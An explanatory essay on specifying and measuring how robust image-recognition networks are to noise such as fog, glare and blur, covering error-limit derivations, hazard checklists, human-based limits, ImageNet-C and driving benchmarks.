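Aviation has no settled method for deriving a limit on a network's errors from a limit on harm. Pai reports that industry guidelines were still in preparation in 2025. In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues use the example of an AI system that aligns aircraft with a runway to show how safety assessments at several levels can find failures specific to AI.

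### What fog does to the result

The binomial formula treats the 12 images as 12 separate chances to see the sign, but fog or glare can spoil all of them together. The following example is invented and does not come from Pai. Suppose that the network misses 10% of images in 99% of taxi operations, and that the other 1% take place in fog, where it misses half. The average miss rate is

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.104 per image.

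This is below the maximum of 0.124, so the network seems safe enough. But the chance of missing a sign is

0.99 × 0.00005 + 0.01 × 0.387 = 0.0039 per operation.

The system fails in about 0.39% of operations, some 20 times the limit. It fails as often as a system whose network misses 20% of images in all weathers.

The average in this example is slightly above the 0.1 that Pai specifies, but a stricter limit on the average would not solve the problem. If the network missed 9.5% of images in clear weather, the average would be 0.099 and the failure rate would still be 0.39%. Even a network that never missed a sign in clear weather would fail in 0.39% of operations, although its average miss rate would be 0.005.

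The failure rate in the example is also a low estimate, because it assumes that misses within the fog are independent. If the fog hid the sign completely in half of the foggy operations and had no effect in the rest, the average would hardly change, but the failure rate would be about 0.5%.

An engineer could instead assume nothing about how misses cluster. Every failed operation contains at least seven misses, and the average operation contains 12p misses, so the failure rate cannot be higher than 12p/7. To guarantee the limit on this basis, the engineer could let the network miss only 0.012% of images, about a thousandth of the miss rate allowed under the independence assumption. The allowable miss rate for a real system lies between these two figures, and the engineer needs data on whole approaches to find it.

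Vaicenavicius and colleagues handle the same uncertainty for a car that brakes as soon as one frame shows an obstacle. In their example, the car is allowed one collision per 100,000 km and meets an obstacle every 100 km, so it can miss no more than one obstacle in 1,000. They describe successive frames of sensor data as "certainly not independent" and assume the worst case, in which a car that misses the obstacle in its best frame also misses it in all the others. The miss rate in that best frame must then be 0.001 or less. If the car had five independent frames, a miss rate of 0.25 in each would be enough.

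They use the independence assumption only to show that a system is unsafe. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, which makes a complete miss more likely than independence would imply. A system that exceeds its limit even when errors are assumed to be independent is therefore too dangerous to use, but one that meets the limit may still be unsafe.

### Pai's answer to the independence problem

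Pai acknowledges that the images are a correlated series and that the network's errors on them are not independent. The binomial formula also requires a constant miss rate, which Pai argues holds because every image comes from the same distribution. The fog example violates only the independence condition, since each of the 12 images has the same overall miss rate of 0.104.

Pai still keeps the formula because it is meant to define the requirements, not to verify them. Developers must then test the system on realistic image sequences, in which errors are correlated. Pai also calls the requirements a tolerable worst case, because they are defined to meet the limit and a network with random errors falls between a perfect one and one that is always wrong.

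The second argument is weak. A network that is consistently wrong in fog can miss far more signs than one that errs at random, even if both have the same average miss rate per image, so random errors are not the worst case. The testing condition is more convincing. Pai's first requirement limits missed signs per taxi operation, and a large enough test on real sequences would show the network that fails in fog missing signs at 20 times that limit. A developer who checked only the miss rate per image would approve it. The per-image rate is a useful design target, but the system should be accepted only on the basis of tests on whole approaches, which require far more data.

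### Giving noise its own share of the errors

Pai leaves the network's robustness to noise out of the calculation but proposes a way to include it in future work. Pai regards fragility as a fault in the requirement, and would divide the permitted miss rate of 0.124 into two parts, giving developers one limit for errors due to poor robustness and another for errors on ordinary new images.

The split would work better if it divided missed signs instead of missed images. In the example, fog raises the average miss rate from 0.1 to 0.104. That increase is about 3% of the permitted 0.124, so even a small allowance for robustness would cover it, although fog causes 99% of the missed signs.

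Dividing the per-operation limit between clear weather and fog avoids this. Clear weather uses 0.005 percentage points of the permitted 0.02%, which leaves 0.015 points for fog. Because only 1% of operations are foggy, the system may fail in 1.5% of those. The binomial formula then shows that the network may miss at most a quarter of images in fog. If the best it can do is to miss half of them, the airline can use it in fog in only about one of every 2,600 operations.

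Salay and colleagues use such a split for cars. They treat the tolerable crash probability as a "risk budget" and divide it among the known hazards, keeping the remainder for unidentified ones. For each hazard, they multiply the chance of the situation, the chance of a dangerous series of misses in it, and the chance that those misses cause a crash. They then break down the misses by viewing condition.

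Their worked case is a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, with a LiDAR network that produces ten frames a second. The car's tracking software remembers a detected vehicle until the network has missed it nine times in a row. Simulation showed that interrupting the braking for another five frames could cause a crash, so they count 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames as dangerous. They tested the network on clear-weather data from a German city and used the upper ends of 99% confidence intervals:

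| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes, upper bound | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames missed | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Frames missed, upper bound | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses | 0.001% | 0.2% |

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the calculated risk when scenes are weighted by how often they occur. The network missed a smaller share of crowded frames than of other frames, so this figure is not evidence that it performs worse in crowds. The risk estimate for crowded scenes is high because 67 frames leave so much uncertainty, and more test data from such scenes might reduce it sharply.

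The final bound for this hazard is a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. A car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the bound corresponds to a crash about every 125 hours. Salay and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as a stopped car at every intersection, so the true rate should be lower if misses are independent. Even so, a network with a miss rate of about 5% can be far from demonstrably safe.

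Splitting by condition does not always restore independence. Salay and colleagues argue that errors caused by rain or snow can be independent from frame to frame once the calculation treats such weather as a separate condition. But if the paint of a car ahead reflects the laser badly, it does so in every frame. They accept that if the network misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in all later frames too, and that their formula does not apply to such a car.

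### Braking for pedestrians

The derivation for runway signs can be reused for pedestrian braking with different numbers, because Pai's limit is for a warning that backs up a pilot, while a driverless car may have no backup. If the car used the same 12 images and six detections, a limit of one miss in a million encounters would allow a miss rate of about 5.5% per image. That limit is 200 times as strict as Pai's but would require a network only about twice as good, which should make an engineer suspicious of the assumption that misses are independent.

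The same number of missed detections is more dangerous in one long gap than scattered over time. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues varied how much of the time a simulated car failed to detect the vehicle ahead and how long the gaps lasted on average. The length of the gaps affected collisions much more. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that gaps of more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of simulated motorway runs. The collisions happened after the vehicle ahead had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked late. The experimenters caused these gaps on purpose, so the result is evidence of how much harm a gap does but not of how often noise produces one.

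A requirement can limit gaps in detection directly. SMIRK, a prototype pedestrian braking system described in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. It also must not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres more than once in 99% of five-image sequences. The second requirement is stricter. If a network missed 7% of images independently, about 4% of sequences would contain two or more misses, four times as many as the requirement allows. SMIRK's designers adapted most of these numbers from earlier work instead of deriving them from a tolerable crash rate, and they limited the system to daytime driving in clear weather.

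*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) starts from a crash rate and concludes that, for motorway driving, the probability of a severe miss must be below 10⁻⁴ if the vehicle is to match human drivers. The calculation assumes that the chance of a miss does not depend on speed, which is reasonable only while the sensors' range exceeds the car's stopping distance. Fog can reduce the range below that distance.

### Reading scans and matching faces

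In medicine, the limit should apply to patients even if the network examines a scan slice by slice. Suppose a tumour appears in five slices of a CT scan, the network misses it in 30% of slices, and one detection is enough to alert a doctor. If the misses were independent, the network would overlook 0.24% of such tumours. If the patient moved and blurred the whole scan, or the tumour was faint, the network might miss it in all five slices together, and the share of tumours overlooked could approach 30%.

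For false positives, independence has the opposite effect. With 300 slices per scan and a false positive rate of 0.1% per slice, independent errors would flag 26% of healthy patients. If the errors were concentrated in a few noisy scans, fewer patients would get a false alarm, though each of those scans would have more marks for a doctor to check. A hospital cannot work out sensitivity or specificity per patient from per-slice results alone, so it should ask the manufacturer for both.

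Police cameras also see the same person in many frames, so a limit on false alerts should be set per person rather than per frame. Suppose the software wrongly matches innocent passers-by to someone on the watchlist in 0.1% of frames, and an alert requires matches in at least three frames out of ten. If errors were independent from frame to frame, about one passer-by in eight million would trigger a false alert. But someone who closely resembles a wanted person may match in every frame. If all the errors came from such lookalikes, the rate would be one in 1,000, the same as with a single frame. Requiring several matches helps prevent false alerts caused by a momentary blur or shadow, but it does little to protect people whose faces the software consistently confuses with someone else's.

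## Specifying the noise a network must withstand

A noise requirement has to state the kind of noise, how severe it may be, which output must stay correct and how many extra errors are acceptable. "Works in fog" is too vague to test, because a developer could choose a thin mist in which almost any network would pass.

### Listing what can go wrong with an image

Developers tend to test the kinds of noise they have already thought of. There are about 10^739,811 possible greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels, so nobody can test them all, and a random sample will miss most rare hazards. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues therefore applied the hazard and operability study, which engineers first used in the chemical industry, to computer vision.

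They followed the light from its source, through the air, to the objects in the scene and into the camera, and then followed the data through the algorithm. For each stage they listed parameters, such as the position of a lamp or the transparency of the air, and combined each parameter with guide words such as "no", "less", "behind" and "faster". The 52 parameters and 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. For each one, the analysts looked for possible meanings and for ways it could destroy information that the algorithm needs. The work took a year and produced 947 entries. These examples come from an annotated copy of the list, *CV-HAZOP Checklist*:

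| Guide word | Parameter | Meaning | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Number of light sources | The scene is dark | The sensor's own noise looks like input |
| In front of | Position of light source | The camera faces the light | Part of the image is overexposed |
| Behind | Position of light source | The light is behind the camera | Transparent objects go undetected |
| Temporal periodic | Intensity of light source | The light flickers out of step with the camera | Brightness changes from image to image |

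The third row shows why a checklist helps, because few people would think of light from behind the camera as a hazard.

To use the list, a developer defines the task and the conditions, then removes the hazards that cannot occur. For a hospital scanner, for example, the developer would remove low sun but keep patient movement. The test images should contain the hazards that remain. In the driving dataset *WildDash*, each test case is labelled with the hazards it contains, so testers can score a network separately on each hazard.

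Hazards also occur together, and *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) warns that covering the whole checklist systematically leads to a combinatorial explosion. With 30 hazards at five severities each, there are 10,875 ways to combine two of them. Driving in rain at night with oncoming headlights combines three. Developers have to leave out most combinations, so they should choose which to include based on how often each occurs and how much harm an error would do.

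### Putting numbers on the conditions

The next step is to set ranges for the conditions that contribute to each hazard. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, use a fault tree to find the conditions that contribute to it, and divide each condition into measurable bands. Fog has five bands, based on visibility: over 1,610 metres, 805 to 1,610, 244 to 805, 60 to 244, and under 60. Rain counts as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour.

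With such bands, an engineer can write a requirement specific enough that a network could fail it. Here is an invented example: "In fog with visibility of 60 to 244 metres, at speeds up to 30 km/h, the network shall miss no more than 1% of pedestrians within 20 metres, counted per encounter." The engineer would derive the 1% from fog's share of the tolerable failure rate. Because the requirement covers only this band, the car must also recognise when visibility drops below 60 metres.

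Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine the boundaries automatically, by fitting decision trees to simulated drives. Their published example shows why a person should check the result. One rule excludes all speeds above about 44 km/h in certain light, while another allows speeds above 57 km/h in the same light if the rain is not too heavy. If the fog figures are visibility in metres, as in their table of bands, two other rules allow fast driving in heavy rain when visibility is poor but forbid it when visibility is good. These boundaries probably reflect quirks of the simulated drives.

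Simulated noise has a similar weakness. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) points out that synthetic images can look realistic to a person and still differ statistically from real ones, which makes test results on them meaningless. A requirement that allows simulated fog should therefore require evidence that the network errs about as often in real fog of the same density. Houben and colleagues note that standard collections of corruptions may also fail to match the noise in the intended use, and that relying on them can make developers overconfident.

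### A limit based on what people can see

Bands of fog or rain define the conditions but not how much noise a network should be expected to handle. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes using people as the standard, so a change to an image that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the network's.

To apply the rule, they needed a single scale for very different changes. The settings of an image editor would not work, because brightening a dark photograph makes a car easier to see and brightening a pale one makes it harder. They used two existing measures of image quality instead. The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) is infinite when people cannot see a change at all. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's information survives. It is 1 for a perfect copy, lower for a degraded one and above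 1 for an improved one. The visual change, Δv, is then

- 0, if VSNR is infinite or VIF is above 1
- 1 − VIF, otherwise.

In one of their pictures of a car, extra brightness gives a Δv of 0.507 and heavy blur gives 0.985.

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) offers some independent support for this choice. It compared 13 image measures with labels recording whether altered industrial images were still valid as tests. VIF had the second-highest correlation with the labels, at 0.70, which still leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Mean squared error, a common measure of pixel differences, had a correlation of only 0.23 in absolute value.

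Calculating Δv requires the clean original. A tester who adds fog to a clear photograph has this original, but a car driving through fog does not. Δv can therefore set the severity of a laboratory test, but the limits of the operational design domain must be defined by a quantity that the car can estimate, such as visibility in metres.

### Keeping answers correct and keeping them the same

Hu and colleagues turned the rule into two requirements, each with its own limit on Δv.

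Correctness-preservation requires the network to be at least as accurate on changed images as on the originals, for all changes up to a limit t_c. To check this, the tester needs to know the right answers.

Prediction-preservation requires the network to keep its answers, right or wrong, for changes up to a limit t_p. Even a faint change alters a few answers, so the baseline is the share of answers that stay the same under the mildest 5% of changes. The tester doesn't need to know the right answers, which saves a lot of labelling.

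The difference matters when noise corrects as many answers as it spoils. Suppose a network gets 90 of 100 clean pictures right. Frost makes it wrong on five of those and right on five others. Its accuracy is still 90%, so it meets the correctness requirement despite the five new errors. But ten of its answers have changed, so it would probably fail the second requirement.

Neither requirement ensures that a network is good enough to use. A network with an accuracy of 60% can meet both if noise doesn't lower its accuracy. Both requirements therefore have to be combined with a limit on the error rate itself, like the ones derived from a tolerable rate of harm.

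### What people tolerated

To find the limits, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose "car" or "not car". For each of eight kinds of change, the experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged each picture. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. Hu and colleagues then sorted the pictures by Δv and used a statistical test to estimate where people's performance began to drop.

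| Change | Limit for accuracy (t_c) | Limit for keeping answers (t_p) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue shifts | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For frost, a network's accuracy must not fall for changes up to 0.84, and its answers must stay as stable as under the faintest frost for changes up to 0.91. The second limit is surprisingly high, because people whose accuracy has dropped must have changed some of their answers. The limits' different baselines may explain part of the gap, and chance may explain the rest. The brightness limits are also uncertain, because the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86, which differ from the values in its table.

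The limits range from 0.28 to 0.98 depending on the kind of change, so Δv does not measure how hard a picture is for people. At a Δv of 0.6, people still recognised cars through frost but not reliably through colour jitter. An engineer therefore cannot use the frost limit for snow or smoke and needs a new experiment for each.

The limits also depend on the images. On the small, blurry images of CIFAR-10, both frost limits were only 0.61. Repeating the analysis on random subsets of the main experiment gave consistent results, so a developer can reuse a limit for similar images from the same source, but not for images from a different camera.

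The limits also depend on viewing time. Showing an image for a fifth of a second keeps the comparison with machines fair, because a network's computation is also brief. But a radiologist may study a scan for minutes and would probably tolerate more noise than these participants did, so limits from a rapid experiment could be too lenient for a medical network.

### Why no network passed

Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. But the pass rule was so strict that even a network unaffected by noise would nearly always have failed.

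A network passed only if its accuracy gap (clean minus noisy) was zero or less after the tester added 1.645 standard deviations for uncertainty. A network whose true gap is exactly zero would pass by chance only 5% of the time. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, had a gap of 0.45 percentage points under Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61. Adding the uncertainty raised the gap to 1.45 points, so ResNet50 failed. Several networks had slightly negative gaps on the prediction requirement and still failed.

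The remedy is to allow a small loss, chosen beforehand, as the MASAI trial of breast screening did with its margin of 20%. If a loss of two percentage points had been allowed, ResNet50 would have passed the correctness test for Gaussian noise. Some failures were more serious. One network's accuracy fell by eight points on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, far more than any reasonable margin would allow.

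The requirement should apply to each level of severity separately, because the average loss of accuracy can stay within the margin even when the loss under the heaviest frost is large. For a safety function, it should also limit how many cars the network misses, rather than the overall loss of accuracy.

The method leaves out noise that unfolds over time. Hu and colleagues kept 954 of the 1,470 entries in a version of the checklist, dropping those that involve timing because a single altered image cannot represent them. Neither requirement covers a flickering light that hides a pedestrian for half a second, although long gaps in detection are especially dangerous for a moving car.

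### Where people fail, or see less than the machine

When fog is too thick for people to recognise pedestrians, the human limit no longer requires the network to recognise them either. Suppose that 1% of encounters with pedestrians happen in fog, and that in 30% of those a person could not see the pedestrian in time. The human limit would then exempt 0.3% of all encounters. The car maker in the earlier example could accept one failure to brake per million encounters, but the exempted encounters alone could add up to 3,000 failures per million.

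The rule is reasonable for the network, which cannot recover information that the image lacks, but it should not be applied to the whole car. The manufacturer still has to deal with the exempted encounters by adding a sensor that works in fog, reducing speed or keeping the car off the road. Copying human behaviour is not safe, because people often drive too fast for the distance they can see.

The opposite difficulty arises when a network uses signals that people cannot perceive. A radiologist cannot interpret a CT scanner's raw measurements until software turns them into a picture, so a developer cannot compare the network's decisions on the raw data with a human's. Δv does not help either, because VIF relies on the statistics of natural scenes. A developer could compare the network with a radiologist who reads the finished picture, but that would set the standard too low if the raw data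 contain more information than the picture. It would be better to vary the X-ray dose or the patient's movement and check the network's answers against biopsies or later diagnoses.

The rule can require the impossible even with ordinary pictures. A network might detect early disease from a fine texture that no doctor can see, and a slight blur might erase that texture. The blur would not change the doctor's decision, because the doctor never used the texture, so the rule would require the network to keep giving the same answer after losing the evidence for it.

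The rule works well when the network depends on an irrelevant detail. If a new scanner's grain differs too slightly for a radiologist to notice, but the network's diagnoses change, the network has probably learned something about the old scanner. To tell this case from the previous one, the hospital has to find out whether the lost detail predicted disease.

### Are adversarial perturbations a safety matter?

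Engineers disagree about whether a safety requirement should cover attacks as well as noise. Houben and colleagues suggest that resistance to adversarial perturbations may be more a matter of security, while resistance to natural corruptions is highly relevant to safety. The argument for separating them is that attacks, unlike fog, don't occur at a natural rate.

When conventional aviation software cannot cope with unusual inputs, engineers take this as evidence that its requirements were inadequate. Pai applies the same reasoning to networks, arguing that if a small disturbance makes one fail, its developers did not properly define the operational design domain or how often each input occurs within it. The safety requirement should therefore cover abnormal inputs from the start.

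Pai's argument is persuasive for natural noise, because a developer who never specified glare has no grounds for calling a failure in glare unforeseeable. The argument is weaker for attacks. Pai defines a network's failure probability as the total probability of all the inputs on which it errs. A precisely chosen pattern of pixels almost never occurs by accident, so it adds practically nothing to that total, but an attacker can make it occur every time. In the runway example, Pai sets this problem aside by assuming that the processing before the network introduces no adversarial changes.

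Hu and colleagues' rule has a similar ambiguity. As worded, it covers attacks, because a perturbation too faint to see doesn't change a person's decision. But the formal requirements average over randomly chosen amounts of frost, blur and so on, which will almost never produce an attack. A network could therefore meet both requirements and still be easy to fool with one.

A crash caused by sabotage harms its victims as much as any other crash, so a developer can't ignore attacks. But attacks need a separate requirement that specifies what the attacker can do (such as put stickers on a road sign or alter the camera's data) instead of a failure rate. A combined requirement would let a developer offset a serious weakness to attack with good results in rain.

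### What Article 15 requires

The EU's AI Act makes a similar separation. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their working lives. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in their surroundings, which would include poor light or a dirty lens. The article deals with adversarial examples separately, under cybersecurity. Providers must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy.

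That last duty is useful to a buyer, but a provider could meet it with a figure for clean images. The Act does not list kinds of noise, set severities or define "appropriate". Article 15 also does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle approval law. However, the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as police biometrics, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were late with the technical standards meant to turn phrases like "appropriate level" into requirements a manufacturer can check. A hospital or police force that buys a system before those dates can specify the kinds of noise, their severities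 and the permitted rise in errors in the contract.

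## Measuring how much noise raises the error rate

Researchers usually measure the effect of noise by adding one kind of noise, at several strengths, to images with known answers and counting the network's errors at each strength. Each noisy image shows the same scene as a clean one, so any difference in the error rate comes from the noise. Comparing photographs from foggy and clear days does not isolate the effect of fog, because traffic and light also differ.

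Testers have to keep the decision threshold that the system uses in service. Suppose a hospital's network flags scans that score above 0.5, and blur lowers the scores of many real tumours to 0.4, so the network misses them. A tester who reset the threshold to 0.35 for the blurred scans would find most of these tumours and report a much smaller effect than patients would experience. The tester should also count the answers that changed from right to wrong, because the net loss of accuracy can be smaller than this count if other answers changed from wrong to right.

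### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that became a model for later tests. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs: three kinds of grain, four kinds of blur, four imitations of weather or daylight, and four digital changes such as JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 noisy versions of every photograph. The fog varies between photographs even at the same severity, so a network can't succeed by learning a single fog pattern.

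To sum up the results for one corruption, they add the network's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same total for AlexNet, the 2012 classifier:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

where E is the network's error rate at each severity and A is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE, in percent. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for difficulty, since fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does.

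These invented error rates for fog show how the calculation works:

| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network | 24% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| AlexNet | 44% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% |

The new network's CE, which is relative to AlexNet, is 300/385, or 78%. Its actual error rate in the thickest fog is 80%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error rate before dividing. In the example it is 180/165, or 109%, because fog raises the new network's error rate more than AlexNet's, even though the new network makes fewer errors at every level of fog. They found much the same with real networks. ResNet-50 had a lower clean error rate than AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%) and a lower mCE (76.7 against 100), but it was no more robust by the relative measure. Most of the improvement on noisy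 images came from better recognition in general.

The mean corruption error (mCE), which is measured relative to AlexNet's errors, is useful mainly for comparing networks. A safety engineer needs the error rates themselves, because the tolerable failure rate does not depend on AlexNet's performance.

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests whether a network's answers are stable over time. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph changes slightly from one frame to the next, for instance by tilting or getting brighter. The score is the share of steps at which the network's answer changes. A network with unstable answers could intermittently fail to detect a pedestrian. A stable network is not necessarily safe, however, because one that gives the same wrong answer in every frame gets a perfect score.

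### How recent classifiers score

Image classifiers have become much more robust since 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter network from Meta and compares it with other large networks. In each case, a simple classifier trained on ImageNet took the large network's output as its input.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
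| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP 18B | 87.9% | 33.0 |

If these scores use the AlexNet scale, DINOv3's score of 19.6 is about a quarter of ResNet-50's 76.7, while its error rate on clean images is about half of ResNet-50's. Robustness would then have improved faster than accuracy. On either scale, DINOv3 mislabelled no more than about a fifth of the corrupted images on average. This is a large improvement, but still far from the error rates that safety functions require.

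Accuracy on clean images does not predict how these networks rank on corrupted ones. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images but does much worse on corrupted images.

Newer sets of corruptions remain difficult, at least for small networks. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested DeiT-S, a small classifier modified to save computation, on a harder set at the highest severity. Its accuracy was 66.4% under one kind of grain, 31.4% with wave patterns and 18.7% with "inverse sparkles". The average across the six corruptions in the table below was 47%, which is a poor guide to the worst result.

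| Corruption | DeiT-S | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Brownish noise | 66.4% | 60.4% |
| Checkerboard | 62.7% | 64.1% |
| Caustic refraction | 53.6% | 51.3% |
| Blue noise | 50.4% | 53.1% |
| Sine waves | 31.4% | 24.6% |
| Inverse sparkles | 18.7% | 18.0% |

Which of the two networks does better also depends on the type of corruption. ViT-S does better than the other network on blue noise but worse on brownish noise, though both are forms of grain.

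### Cameras and LiDAR in bad weather

A self-driving car has to locate objects as well as name them. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, tested how well 3D object detectors do this on corrupted data. They applied 27 simulated corruptions, at five severities each, to recordings from KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of driving data, and called the corrupted versions KITTI-C and nuScenes-C.

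The scores in the next table are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. The KITTI scores are for cars, and a detection counts only if its box closely matches the car's true position and size. The nuScenes scores cover ten kinds of object and use a different test of position, so they can't be compared with the KITTI scores. Each noisy score is an average over the five severities.

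| Condition | nuScenes: cameras (BEVFormer) | nuScenes: LiDAR (CenterPoint) | nuScenes: both (BEVFusion) | KITTI: LiDAR (PV-RCNN) | KITTI: both (Focals Conv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 34.8 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 66.1 | 51.6 | 41.3 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 | 79.5 | 44.6 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 64.4 | 79.9 | 81.0 |
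| Grain in the camera image | 15.0 | – | 64.4 | – | 81.0 |
| Random errors in LiDAR distances | – | 45.8 | 60.6 | 65.1 | 82.1 |

The camera detector lost 86% of its score in simulated snow and nearly two-thirds with grain in the camera images. Adding LiDAR protected detection well against grain, since the LiDAR data stayed clean. On nuScenes, the combined camera and LiDAR system also scored highest in every kind of weather.

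On KITTI, combining camera and LiDAR made the results in bad weather worse. In fog, the LiDAR detector lost 5 points, while Focals Conv, which uses both sensors, lost 41. Bad weather corrupts both inputs, and Focals Conv's output still depended on misleading camera images. When Dong and colleagues added noise to both sensors at once, it scored lower than detectors that used LiDAR alone. A fault tree that treated the two sensors as independent would miss this, because a corrupted camera image can cause an error that LiDAR alone would have avoided.

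Training data may explain why the results differ between the two collections. KITTI contains mostly clear weather, while nuScenes includes some rain, and Dong and colleagues suggest that this prepared the nuScenes detectors for bad weather. The detectors also have different designs, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the data.

The worst condition on nuScenes was error in correcting LiDAR measurements for the car's own movement, which a developer who tested only fog, snow and glare would miss. Software has to make this correction because a LiDAR takes a fraction of a second to scan its surroundings. When Dong and colleagues added small errors to the correction, BEVFusion's score fell from 68.5 to 27.6, and the score of another combined detector, TransFusion, fell from 66.4 to 9.0.

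Newer detectors have reduced the average loss only a little. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports that its lighter version scored 63.1 on average under the nuScenes-C corruptions, 6.7 points below its clean score, compared with an average loss of 7.4 points for BEVFusion. DepthFusion lost fewer than three points in the weather tests, so its larger losses came from other types of corruption.

### Driving models that work with language

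Some developers now use vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, to describe a road scene or plan a car's next move. These models can appear robust because they hardly use the image.

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models (VLMs) on questions about driving scenes, using clean images, images with 15 types of corruption, and no image. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35.4 out of 100 for describing the scene from clean images, 35.3 from corrupted ones and 36.5 without an image. People's scores fell from 47.7 with clean images to 38.3 with corrupted ones, so the corruptions did remove useful information.

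Another AI model graded those answers and gave credit for good explanations, which could have rewarded fluent guessing. But multiple-choice accuracy showed the same pattern:

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |

There were three choices, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The questions contained some clues, such as which camera had captured an object and where the object was in the picture. In the original data, the answer to most questions about the car's own movement was "going straight". Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, but the models could still guess from the wording.

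The large Qwen2-VL model lost far more accuracy than the small one when a black image replaced the original. This loss is evidence that the large model was using the image, although a robustness test would normally treat it as a weakness. A black image is therefore a useful control in any noise test, because if a model is just as accurate without a picture, its accuracy in fog doesn't measure how well it sees.

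These models date from 2024 or earlier. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer ones under simulated glare, fog, motion blur and dirt on the lens. The table gives their accuracy in glare on two sets of about 1,000 questions. The NuScenes-QA questions are about what is in the scene, and the DrivingVQA questions come from the French driving theory test.

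| Model | NuScenes-QA, clean | NuScenes-QA, glare | DrivingVQA, clean | DrivingVQA, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 55.2% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 50.4% | 50.9% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 45.5% | 45.0% |

Glare reduced the number of questions Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly on NuScenes-QA by nearly a third. It had no clear effect on any model on the theory questions, since a change of a point or so could easily be chance with 1,000 questions. Models can probably answer many of those questions from knowledge of driving rules, without much help from the picture. The NuScenes-QA result is more relevant to a car that has to notice a pedestrian.

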